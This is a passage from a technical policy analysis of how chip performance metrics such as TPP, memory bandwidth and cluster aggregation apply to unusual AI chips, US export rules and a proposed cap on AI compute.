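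The card carries two processors. Each has a TPP of 9,600 at 8 bits (1,200 × 8) and 19,200 at 4 bits (4,800 × 4). The higher figure counts, so each processor equals 1.2 H100s by this measure. d-Matrix claims that a server with eight cards produces 60,000 tokens per second with Llama 3 8B, at one millisecond per token. That is 960 trillion operations per second, or 5% of the server's 8-bit peak. As with Groq, replying quickly means using little of the multipliers' capacity.

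Analog chips differ even more from GPUs. They store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies each input as a voltage, and the current through the cell is the voltage times the conductance. If two cells have conductances of 3 and 2, in arbitrary units, and their inputs are 4 and 5, currents of 12 and 10 flow into a shared wire and add up to 22. The chip has done two multiplications and one addition without digital multiplier or adder circuits.

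It is still possible to count the operations. A research chip that IBM described in 2023 has 64 arrays of 256 × 256 cells, and each cell contributes one MAC whenever the chip reads the arrays:

64 × 256 × 256 × 2 = 8.4 million operations per reading

IBM reported a maximum of 63.1 trillion operations per second for its chip, or about 7.5 million readings per second. In a more accurate mode, the chip reached 16.1 trillion operations per second.

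The main problem is bit length, because the inputs to IBM's chip have 8 bits, but a conductance is a physical quantity that drifts and varies slightly between readings. One could estimate an equivalent number of bits from the noise, but the estimate would change with the temperature, the age of the chip and the reading mode. The fixed factor of 8 in the 2022 rule was crude, but it avoided this difficulty. It gives IBM's chip a score of 505, or 129 in the accurate mode. The H100's score is more than 30 times as high, so analog chips of this size would do little to undermine a cap. Patel and Singh also judge that photonic chips, which calculate with light, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, are not ready for production at the scale of the largest models.

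Peak rates can also mislead when weights stay in place, because they assume that all the chip's arrays work at once, and each array can multiply only by the weights it holds. Wang, Chong and Fong (2026), in *LLM Inference on IMC-NoC Architecture with Balanced Dataflow and Fine-Grained Parallelism*, explain that in-memory arrays typically have at most 128 × 128 cells. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns fills 1,024 arrays of that size. In a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a tenth of its experts, the arrays that hold the other nine-tenths are idle for that token. A GPU can use the same multipliers for whichever expert it needs. With many requests, more arrays are busy because different tokens use different experts, but a chip with a high TPP may still perform relatively few operations.

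In-memory arrays also can't run the whole model. Attention multiplies two matrices that the chip has only just calculated, and storing one of them as fixed weights each time would be impractical. Wang and colleagues therefore add digital units to their design. Those units would be enough for the chip to qualify as having "digital processing units" under the current export entry, but counting only their operations would miss most of the arithmetic, which happens in the arrays.

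Some designs keep the weights in DRAM and put the processors beside it. Kiyawat and colleagues designed one such system. In simulations, it generated text with a 7-billion-parameter model up to 10.3 times as fast as an H100, although the H100 was better at large matrix multiplications. Ranking the two systems by peak rate would put them in the wrong order for this task, even though the definition of an operation causes no trouble here.

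### One model fixed in silicon

Taalas, a Canadian startup, builds a model's weights permanently into the chip. It announced its first product, HC1, in February 2026. The chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B or versions of that model with small adjustments. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user.

When weights are fixed in a circuit, it is unclear what counts as a multiplication. A general multiplier must accept any two numbers, but a circuit that always multiplies by 6 can add four times the input to twice the input. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place, which the wiring can do without any arithmetic. Multiplying by 6 therefore takes one addition, and multiplying by 8 takes none. If a regulator counted the operations such a circuit executes, the total would depend on the digits of the weights.

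The number of operations in the mathematics is easy to work out, because the chip has only one possible job. The model has 8 billion parameters, so

17,000 × 2 × 8 billion = 272 trillion operations per second

This rate is for one user, and the peak may be higher if the chip can process several requests at once. An H100 could in theory perform seven times as many operations per second in FP8, enough for about 124,000 tokens per second with this model, but only by serving many users together.

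If the inputs have 8 bits, HC1's equivalent TPP is 2,176. The die is about 815 square millimeters, so the performance density would be 2.7, and the chip would fall into neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b. With 16-bit inputs, the TPP would be 4,352 and the density 5.3, which would put the chip in 3A090.b. Taalas could claim a TPP of zero if it argued that HC1 performs no MACs.

According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 limit on the computing power that data centers provide to Chinese companies covers items in 3A090 and a few related entries. A data center filled with chips outside those entries appears to escape the limit, however many it has. For now, the chips would offer only a small and rather old model. A version with a stronger model would create a more serious gap.

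### Lookup tables and logarithms

A chip can also avoid multiplication by calculating the possible answers in advance. Suppose four inputs are 7, 4, 9 and 2, and each weight is either 0 or 1. There are 16 possible sums, and the chip can compute them all with 11 additions. If the weights are 1, 0, 1 and 1, it looks up the entry for that pattern, which is 18.

The saving comes from using the table many times. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, each output combines the same four inputs with different weights. By the standard count, this takes

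4 × 4,096 × 2 = 32,768 operations

With the table, each output takes one lookup and one addition to its running total. The chip performs 4,107 additions, including the 11 that build the table, so counting executed additions and multiplications gives a total that is too low by a factor of eight. Models with 4-bit weights can use the same method with one lookup for each bit of the weight, which takes 16,395 additions and reduces the undercount to a factor of two.

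Counting every step that combines a weight with an input as one MAC would close the gap for ternary models, but it would undercount these lookups, because each one combines four weights with four inputs. The rule should count weight-input pairs instead, so that each lookup counts as four MACs, or eight operations.

Logarithmic chips replace multiplication with addition. To multiply 8 by 4, which are 2^3 and 2^2, a chip can add the exponents and get 2^5, or 32. Most numbers aren't exact powers of two, so the chip has to either approximate or store logarithms with fractional parts. One approximation, L-Mul, uses addition in place of multiplying the mantissas of floating-point numbers. The exact product of 1 + a and 1 + b is 1 + a + b + ab, and L-Mul replaces ab with a small constant. With three mantissa bits the constant is 1/8, so 1.5 × 1.5 becomes 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 2.125 instead of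 2.25.

A raw operation count can handle L-Mul well enough. L-Mul replaces each multiplication with one or two additions, and the chip still has to add the result to a running total, so the count stays about the same or rises slightly. TPP is less reliable here because the manufacturer could claim a score of zero, as it could for a ternary chip that has no multipliers.

The 2022 export rule would have been harder to avoid in this way because it counted all integer operations, even "bit-manipulation operations". But one commenter told BIS that this wording seemed to cover any data processing and asked about parts for network routers and switches. BIS replied that it hadn't meant to control telecommunications equipment. Counting only MACs excludes such equipment much more neatly, but the definition of a MAC needs to include the substitutes.

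### Programmable logic

Programmable chips, usually called FPGAs, contain thousands of small circuits that the owner can connect in different ways. Some are ready-made multiplier blocks. The rest are general logic cells, which can also form multipliers, though less efficiently.

An FPGA's peak rate depends on how it is configured. A chip with 4,000 multiplier blocks running at 500 million cycles per second performs 4 trillion operations per second if each block completes one multiply-accumulate (MAC) per cycle and each MAC counts as two operations. Packing two 8-bit multiplications into each block doubles the rate to 8 trillion. The designer can raise it further by turning unused logic cells into multipliers, until the chip runs out of cells or wiring, or the design becomes too complicated to run at full speed. The "maximum value theoretically possible" therefore depends on the designer's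 skill.

Published rates for programmable chips are low. *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists up to 6.2 TFLOPS for AMD's VU13P and more than 50 TOPS for its VCK5000. If those are 32-bit and 8-bit operations, the TPPs are about 200 and 400. A chip would need 200 TOPS at 8-bit precision to reach a TPP of 1,600, the lowest export threshold.

The commenter who raised this problem with BIS suggested borrowing a measure from other export entries for programmable chips. One of them, 3A991.d, uses the number of input and output connections, which is easy to check but has little to do with arithmetic speed. A better rule for export control would be to rate the chip at the highest speed that the manufacturer or any published design has achieved, and to raise the rating if someone achieves more. For a cap on an operator, the regulator could rate the configuration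 the operator loads. But the owner can load another in seconds, so the regulator would need a record of every change.

### Whether one unit can cover all these chips

Some critics argue that FLOP/s has become an inconsistent unit because chips differ in their number formats and basic operations. They would model each type of chip separately instead of reducing them all to one figure. One of their examples is RNGD, an inference chip from the South Korean company FuriosaAI. RNGD performs tensor contractions in place of matrix multiplications, and the critics argue that one of its FLOPs does more computation per unit of data than a GPU's.

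A tensor is a table of numbers that can have more than two dimensions, and a contraction multiplies two tensors and adds up the products along the dimensions they share. Suppose one tensor measures 2 × 3 × 30, the other measures 30 × 4, and they share the dimension of length 30. The result has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 numbers, and each takes 30 MACs:

24 × 30 × 2 = 1,440 operations

A GPU can treat the first tensor as two matrices of 3 rows and 30 columns. Multiplying each by the second tensor takes 720 operations, so the total is again 1,440. A contraction chip may load each number from memory fewer times, which would keep its multipliers busier and let it run closer to its peak rate. Each operation is still one multiplication or one addition.

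FuriosaAI lists 256 trillion operations per second for its chip at 16 bits, 512 trillion at 8 and 1,024 trillion at 4. The usual formula gives a TPP of 4,096 at all three precisions. The die is about 650 square millimeters, so the density is about 6.3 and the chip belongs in 3A090.a.

The example therefore supports a weaker claim, that peak rates are a poor guide to how much a chip gets done. The critics are right about that, and their stronger claim is true of some other designs, because an analog reading, a table lookup and a fixed-weight circuit don't contain the operations a GPU datasheet would list. The table shows how the formula applies to each type.

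| Chip | Rate (trillions per second) | Bit length | TPP | H100s | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 | 8 | 36,912 | 2.3 | None |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 | 8 | 20,136 | 1.3 | Bit length of TF32 |
| Groq 3 | 1,200 | 8 | 9,600 | 0.6 | None |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 25,000 | 16 | 400,000 | 25 | Dense or sparse rate |
| d-Matrix Corsair (one processor) | 4,800 | 4 | 19,200 | 1.2 | None |
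| FuriosaAI RNGD | 512 | 8 | 4,096 | 0.26 | None |
| IBM analog chip | 63.1 | 8 (2022 rule) | 505 | 0.03 | Weights have no bit length |
| Taalas HC1 | 272 (from its output) | 8 (assumed) | 2,176 | 0.14 | May contain no multipliers |

Separate models for each type of chip make sense for forecasting, because a Groq system and a GPU cluster run into different constraints as they grow. They would work badly in a cap, because an operator could use up its allowance for GPUs and then start on its allowance for in-memory chips. If the law allowed only one type per operator, companies would choose whichever type had the most generous limit. Regulators would also have to decide which type a chip belonged to, and many chips combine several types.

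To apply a cap to an AI system, a regulator also has to add up the work done by different kinds of chips. NVIDIA, for example, designed its Groq 3 racks to work alongside Rubin GPUs on the same model. Since both carry out parts of the same calculation, the operations in that calculation are the obvious common unit.

### Counting by equivalent work

The fallback for unusual chips is to count the operations an ordinary implementation of the same model would need. A chip that multiplies an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix counts as doing 2 × M × N × K operations, whether it uses multipliers, analog currents or lookup tables. The 2022 rule on primitive computational units is a precedent, although its formula would need correcting so that each weight-input pair counts once.

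The equivalent-work rule also settles how to count some work on ordinary chips. Strassen's algorithm, for instance, multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but uses more additions. Under this rule, the job counts as eight multiplications and four additions whichever algorithm the chip uses. That is 12 operations by the exact count, or 16 by the usual convention of two per MAC.

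To enforce a cap on operations performed, the regulator needs to know the model's structure and how many tokens it processes, but nothing about the chip. For a cap on hardware, the manufacturer would have to state how many weight-input pairs the chip can process per second. For an analog chip, this is the number of cells times the number of readings per second. For a lookup chip, it is the number of lookups per second times the number of pairs in each lookup. For a fixed-model chip, it is the maximum number of tokens per second times the number of active parameters.

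A bit-weighted cap would still need a bit length for each pair. The bit length of the inputs works for lookup, logarithmic and fixed-weight chips, as long as the weights have no more bits than the inputs. For analog chips, the old factor of 8 is a reasonable default, and the regulator could raise it if someone built an analog chip accurate enough to replace 16-bit arithmetic.

An inspector can check part of this by timing a chip on matrices of known size, or on its built-in model if it can't run anything else. The January 2026 rule already requires an independent US laboratory to confirm the TPP of chips before they go to China, and allows it to test a sample from each batch. A timing test can't establish the peak, because the software may be slow by accident or design, but it does set a minimum, so a chip that completes 272 trillion equivalent operations per second can't have a rating of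 zero.

Equivalent work has no clear meaning for a model that has no ordinary implementation. Researchers can train a network of lookup tables directly, without any underlying weights. A table with four one-bit inputs can represent rules that no single weighted sum can, such as "output 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1", so there is no matrix of the same size to count. A regulator could compare such a network with the smallest conventional model that performs equally well, but the result would depend on the test and on how well the conventional model was trained. No leading language model currently works this way. A law could let the regulator set a conversion factor if one does, and require operators to report such a model before running it at scale.

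## Memory bandwidth: what operation counts miss

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads data from memory), even though bandwidth usually limits how fast the chip generates text. A chip with low TPP and high bandwidth can therefore generate text faster than one with several times its TPP. NVIDIA built such a chip, the H20, for sale in China.

### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a program. It depends on the program's operations per byte, which is the number of operations divided by the number of bytes the chip moves to or from memory. Patel and Singh give the formula:

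achievable rate = the lower of (peak rate) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

A program is memory-bound if it performs fewer operations per byte than the chip's peak rate divided by its memory bandwidth. The arithmetic units are then idle some of the time until data arrives. Above that threshold, the program is compute-bound.

KubeDojo's *GPU Memory Hierarchy and Bandwidth Math for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second for the H100 (SXM version). With its dense 16-bit rate, the changeover is at

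989.5 trillion / 3.35 trillion = about 295 operations per byte

When the chip runs Llama 3 8B for one user at 16 bits, the 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. Each new token takes two operations per weight, or 16 billion operations, which is 1 operation per byte. Reading the weights for each token takes 4.8 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 209 tokens per second. At that rate it performs 3.35 trillion operations per second, a third of 1% of its peak.

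Serving requests together in a batch raises throughput because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. A batch of 512 requests has 512 operations per byte. Reading the weights still takes 4.8 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes 8.3, so the work is compute-bound. The chip produces about 62,000 tokens per second in total, but each user gets 121 per second instead of 209. The work changes from memory-bound to compute-bound at a batch of 295.

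Running the model at 8 bits doesn't change this point, because it doubles both the operations per byte and the H100's peak rate. If the chip stores the weights in 8 bits but calculates in 16, the point falls to a batch size of about 148.

This calculation leaves out the key-value cache, the data a model keeps about the earlier text in each request. Each request has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce how much cache the chip must read per request. For Llama 3 8B, Patel and Singh put the cache at 537 megabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens. Once the weights are loaded, an H100 has room for 119 such requests. To produce the next token for each request, the chip reads all 80 gigabytes of its memory, which takes 24 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 2 milliseconds.

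More memory capacity would not make decode compute-bound. In the time the H100 needs for one token's arithmetic, it can read about 54 megabytes, and a request's cache reaches that size after roughly 400 tokens of text. Beyond that length, each added request adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so decode is memory-bound at any batch size.

Prefill is rarely limited by memory bandwidth, because processing a prompt of 2,000 tokens uses each weight as often as generating one token for each of 2,000 requests in a batch. In *How fast can an LLM go?*, Finn finds that prefill is compute-bound in every configuration of a benchmark, even with a single request.

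### The H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit under the thresholds that BIS introduced in October 2023. IFP lists the chip's rates as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8, so its TPP is 2,368. The die is the same size as the H100's, which gives a performance density of 2.9. At that density, a data-center chip falls in 3A090.b once its TPP reaches 2,400, so the H20 was just below that threshold.

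None of the thresholds covered memory, so NVIDIA could give the H20 more of it than the H100 has.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit rate (trillions per second) | 989.5 | 148 | 0.15 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 1.2 |
| Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 1.19 |
| Changeover at 16 bits (operations per byte) | 295 | 37 | 0.13 |

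The next table applies the roofline model to Llama 3 8B at 16 bits. The figures are upper limits, and real programs would be slower on both chips.

| Work | H100 | H20 | Speed of H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 2,000-token prompt | 32 milliseconds | 216 milliseconds | 0.15 |
| Decode, one short request | 209 tokens per second | 250 tokens per second | 1.19 |
| Decode, as many 4,096-token requests as fit | 4,980 tokens per second | 6,210 tokens per second | 1.25 |
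| Decode, 256 requests of 100 tokens | 44,300 tokens per second | 9,250 tokens per second | 0.21 |

The H20 is much slower at prefill and at decode with many short requests, but it is faster at decode with long texts, despite having less than a sixth of the TPP. Whether it is faster overall depends on how much text the model writes. The H20 takes 184 milliseconds longer to process a 2,000-token prompt and, at the rates in the third row, saves about 0.04 milliseconds on each token of the answer, so it catches up after writing about 4,600 tokens. An ordinary chatbot reply is much shorter than that, but a model that reasons at length before it answers can easily write more.

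In April 2025, IFP called for an end to H20 exports and described the chip as 20% faster than the H100 at inference, a figure from a November 2023 SemiAnalysis article. The H20's memory bandwidth is higher by almost exactly the same percentage, so the figure fits memory-bound decode but not inference as a whole. IFP's broader argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Developers now use inference to generate training data and to train models by reinforcement learning, so a chip that is good at inference also helps build new models. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about 1.3 million H20s.

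To close the gap, IFP proposed that BIS either add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and performance density, or control every data-center chip packaged with the kinds of high-bandwidth memory that already need a license when sold separately. IFP preferred the bandwidth measure because BIS could easily change the threshold.

It also argued that many of the orders probably broke an existing rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defines partly by a speed of 200,000 trillion "single-precision (32-bit)" operations per second. IFP used the H20's TF32 rate of 74 trillion and concluded that about 2,700 chips would reach the limit. At its FP32 rate of 44 trillion, it would take about 4,500.

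The government had already told NVIDIA on April 9 to obtain a license for the H20 and for "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a company filing. This made bandwidth a licensing test for the first time, with a memory threshold of 4,000 gigabytes per second. But the requirement gave no formula for the "combination", so a designer couldn't tell whether a chip with 90% of the H20's memory bandwidth and faster interconnect needed a license. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025).

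That summer the administration changed course and signaled that it might allow the sales (Fortune, 2025). According to Phenomenal World (2025), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded President Trump that the United States was better off if China depended on US-designed chips. Security experts and former officials wrote to the commerce secretary that the reversal was "a strategic misstep". In a Hudson Institute analysis, David Feith also attributes the H20's usefulness for running AI at large scale to its bandwidth.

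In a comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk, a reader makes a more detailed case for leaving bandwidth uncontrolled. The reader predicts that inference will account for at least 90% of demand for AI computing, and argues that if US companies gave up that market, Chinese chipmakers would earn the revenue and could spend it on developing training chips.

Neither Huang nor the ChinaTalk reader disputes that the H20 is fast at decode. Their arguments about trade may be right, but they are irrelevant to a cap that applies to every operator, whichever country made the chips.

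### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security set its first published bandwidth limit for AI processors in January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The limits seem to be based on the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

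A chip that meets both of these limits still needs an export license, although some accounts wrongly describe such chips as free of export controls. The more lenient license review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remains for shipments from a third country or to a Chinese company's data center elsewhere.

Besides having a laboratory confirm the chip's specifications, the exporter must meet other conditions:

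- Sales to China must not delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from them.
- The total TPP of the product shipped to China and Macau must be no more than half of what US customers have received.
- The buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use.

The new policy requires a chip to stay under both limits, whereas under the 2022 test one was enough, so a designer can no longer offset high bandwidth with low TPP. But the bandwidth limit is loose, since the 4,000 gigabytes per second that triggered a license requirement for the H20 in 2025 is well within it.

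*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the two measures as proxies for a chip's ability to train advanced AI. Under the roofline model, the bandwidth limit is more relevant to decode than to training. Training and decode overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model generates large amounts of text during training.

The limit counts only DRAM bandwidth, so it does not restrict chips with all their memory on the die. NVIDIA's Groq 3 reads its on-chip memory at about 150,000 gigabytes per second, which is 45 times the H100's memory bandwidth but does not count toward the limit.

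The notes contain a second exception, for DRAM that a chip reaches over an external link. The link's bandwidth doesn't count as DRAM bandwidth if the exporter has already counted it as "interconnect bandwidth", which exporters must report but the rule doesn't limit. A chip that reads 6,000 gigabytes per second from its own memory and another 2,000 from a shared pool over such links would therefore be rated at 6,000. Officials could still refuse the license, because chips within the limits aren't exempt from needing one.

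The policy still appears to be in force. Morrison Foerster lists no change to it in the November 2026 rule on remote access, which sets its own limit for data centers, measured in TPP. An H200 and an H100 have the same TPP, although the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China under the policy (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside mainland China.

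EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The limits determine which applications are considered, but the number of chips that cross the border depends on officials in both countries.

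### How well TPP predicts inference speed

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) modeled many chip designs that complied with the export limits on TPP, performance density and device bandwidth, and compared them with a restricted chip. The best compliant designs were 4% faster at prefill and 27% faster at decode. The larger gain at decode fits the roofline model, because limits on arithmetic leave a designer free to improve the memory.

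They also tested how closely different measures predict performance, and found that chips with the same TPP run a language model at widely different speeds. Adding limits on a chip's architecture to the existing measures made the spread of results up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical compute performance alone. For example, if chips with the same peak rate took anywhere from 100 to 524 milliseconds for a task, a 42.4-fold reduction would narrow the range from 424 milliseconds to 10. That figure is the best case and comes from modeled designs, so the gain for real products could be much smaller.

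Ning and Wentzlaff recommend that regulators define chips by architectural features as well as peak performance. They would also use these features to distinguish data-center chips from gaming chips, a distinction the export rules now base partly on how a company markets the chip. A gaming chip could have an architecture that suits graphics but is inherently slow at AI. An architectural test is harder to get around than one based on marketing, but the regulator would need to understand chip design well enough to choose the right features and update them.

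### Whether a cap needs a bandwidth limit

A cap on operations performed doesn't need to account separately for memory bandwidth. Generating a token with a given model takes the same number of operations on an H20 as on an H100, so the count already includes the operations for any extra tokens that higher bandwidth makes possible.

A cap on hardware is more difficult. A total TPP of 1.6 billion allows about 101,000 H100s or 676,000 H20s. With the 4,096-token requests in the table above, the H100s could produce about 500 million tokens per second and the H20s 4.2 billion, more than eight times as many. At IFP's assumed price of roughly $12,000 each, the H20s would cost about $8 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford.

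Even so, the H20s would perform only about two-thirds of the allowed 10^20 operations per second, while the H100s would perform about 8%. High bandwidth lets an operator use more of the allowance but doesn't increase it. If lawmakers chose 10^20 because they considered that much computation dangerous, the H20s are within the limit they intended. If they set the figure expecting chips to run at a tenth of their peak, operators with H20s could get several times the intended output.

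In that case a second limit, on combined memory bandwidth, would help. The 101,000 H100s have a combined bandwidth of about 340 million gigabytes per second. A cap at that level would allow only 85,000 H20s, which could produce about 530 million tokens per second on the same requests, close to the H100s' figure. The cap would not affect the 40,000 B200s that the TPP limit allows, because their combined bandwidth is about 320 million gigabytes per second.

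Such a bandwidth limit is hard to apply to chips with on-die memory. If it covers only DRAM, as the January 2026 rule does, it excludes them. If it covers all memory, about 2,270 Groq 3 chips would use up the bandwidth allowance with only 1.4% of the permitted TPP. Together they would have just over a terabyte of memory, too little for some of the largest models. Counting all memory would also raise a GPU's rating, because a GPU has small, very fast memories on its die. The limit would have to count only the memory that holds the model's weights and cache during use, and which memory that is depends on the operator's software.

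A bandwidth limit would also grow weaker as developers reduced the number of bytes read per token. According to Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 2 7B needs 2.1 gigabytes of cache for a 4,096-token text, while the newer and slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs a quarter of that. A method from DeepSeek shrinks the cache to roughly a tenth of its size in the original design. Storing weights in 4 bits also reduces the bytes read per token. Each of these changes would allow more tokens under the same limit in bytes per second, but the number of operations per token would stay about the same.

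Besides bandwidth, operation counts leave out memory capacity and the time chips spend waiting for one another. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) models how these also restrict inference. A law that tried to limit all three would soon resemble a chip specification, and designers would look for properties it didn't limit.

A bandwidth limit is easier to justify for export control than for an inference cap, because an export official has to judge a chip before anyone has used it, and TPP alone understates how well a chip like the H20 performs at decode. For an inference cap on hardware, it would be simpler to set the TPP limit by assuming that operators will use all of it. Operators could also report their chips' memory bandwidth, including that of on-die memory, so that the regulator could estimate how much of the allowance they can use.

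Neither limit would control how fast a single copy of a model generates tokens. At 1,000 tokens per second, a copy with 100 billion active parameters performs 2 × 10^14 operations per second, which is 1/500,000 of the cap. If lawmakers want to prevent an AI from reasoning much faster than people can follow, they should limit each copy's tokens per second.

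## Adding chips up: from one chip to a data center

A cap of 10^20 operations per second applies to tens of thousands of chips at once, so a regulator has to add up their ratings. The addition is easy. For example, a thousand H100s with a TPP of 15,832 each have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. Deciding which chips to include is harder, since that could depend on which building they are in, how fast the links between them are, who owns them or who uses them. US rules have used each of these tests at some point.

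### Computers with many processors

Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), the older export measure, gave added processors less weight than the first. For identical processors that had separate memories and were joined by sufficiently fast links, the weights were as follows:

| Processor | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1 |
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 |
| 257th and later | 0.30 |

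A machine with 1,000 processors therefore scored 353 times as much as one processor:

1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 192 × 0.45 + 744 × 0.30 = 353

Links slower than 20 megabytes per second reduced the weights further. The lower weights accounted for the difficulty of keeping many processors busy on one problem. Keeping them busy is easier in inference, because an operator can run many separate copies of a model that never need to communicate with each other.

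If a cap applied to an operator's total, such discounts would also favor large sites. Two separate 500-processor machines score 203 each, or 406 together. If the operator joins them into one machine, the score falls to 353, even though the number of chips is the same.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which replaced CTP for computers, has no such discounts but covers only a single computer. Its notes include processors that share memory or work together through specially designed hardware, and exclude combinations joined by local or wide area networks. An AI cluster is hard to classify under this test. In a typical server, eight H100s can read one another's memory over NVIDIA's own links, while the servers communicate over a network. If that network counts as a local area network, each server is a separate computer, and the highest APP at the site is the same whether it has one server or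 10,000.

The export rule on supercomputers instead adds up the processing power within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the space 400 racks take up. That is easy to measure, but an operator near the limit could stay under it by spreading the same racks over a larger hall.

### The 10^20 threshold for clusters

The 2023 executive order applied its reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second to clusters of machines in a single data center, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second. Transitively means that if machine A is linked to B, and B to C, all three belong to the cluster even without a link from A to C.

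In September 2024 BIS proposed a reporting rule with a more careful definition, which raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the single-data-center condition, and specified that the theoretical maximum was "without sparsity". The last change alone would have doubled the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold, from 25,300 to 50,500. BIS never adopted the rule.

The proposal still didn't name a number format. It referred to the maximum rate "for AI training", which in 2024 would most naturally have meant 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Developers have since trained large models with 4-bit numbers, so the phrase could now refer to the 4-bit rate. Under that reading, the threshold for B200s would have fallen from 20,000 chips to 10,000 without any change in the law.

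An operator can also avoid a link-speed condition by choosing a slower network, the same weakness NVIDIA exploited with the A800. Slow links seriously hamper training, where chips constantly exchange results, but they barely affect separate copies of a finished model. This condition is therefore a poor fit for an inference cap.

### Quotas for countries

The AI Diffusion Rule added chips up by country, through what is described on a Bureau of Industry and Security page as "specific country allocations" of TPP. Most countries that were neither close US allies nor under an arms embargo could each import up to 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s. At 8 bits, that is 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second. A country's quota for all three years was therefore about the same as Aguirre's cap for a single AI system, if the cap is also measured at 8 bits.

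Imports could exceed the quota, however. A customer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without using any of the quota, so ten customers together could have imported 269 million TPP this way. Large companies from the United States and its close allies could also apply for a special status with separate limits, which let them place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside that group and up to 25% in all such countries combined.

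The Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions also limited how these companies could use their chips. They could not train the most advanced models outside the allied countries without permission, or rent out chips for that purpose to companies based elsewhere. They could still rent out chips for inference. The TPP quota did not distinguish between training and inference, because a chip has the same TPP in either use.

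Officials applied many of the rule's security and customer checks to individual countries and deals instead of enforcing the rule itself, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

### The rule of November 19, 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The new rule closes much of this gap. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

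The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the center will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This total can cover one data center or several "linked data centers". BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Data centers that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

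Dividing the threshold by the bit length converts it to operations per second:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 at 16 bits

12,000,000 / 4 = 3,000,000 trillion, or 3 × 10^18 at 4 bits

The table compares it with other limits. A cap of 10^20 operations per second appears three times because its TPP depends on the bit length.

| Limit | TPP (millions) | Operations per second at 16 bits | H100s | B200s |
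|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | 12 | 7.5 × 10^17 | 758 | 300 |
| Aguirre's reporting level (10^18 at 16 bits) | 16 | 10^18 | 1,011 | 400 |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders per year | 26.9 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1,700 | 673 |
| 10^20 at 4 bits | 400 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 25,300 | 10,000 |
| Diffusion Rule, country quota | 790 | 4.9 × 10^19 | 49,900 | 19,750 |
| 10^20 at 8 bits | 800 | 5 × 10^19 | 50,500 | 20,000 |
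| 10^20 at 16 bits | 1,600 | 10^20 | 101,000 | 40,000 |

The remote-access threshold is fairly close to the level at which Aguirre would require reports, and far below his cap. A rack of 72 of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips has a TPP of about 10.1 million, so it takes two racks to exceed the threshold.

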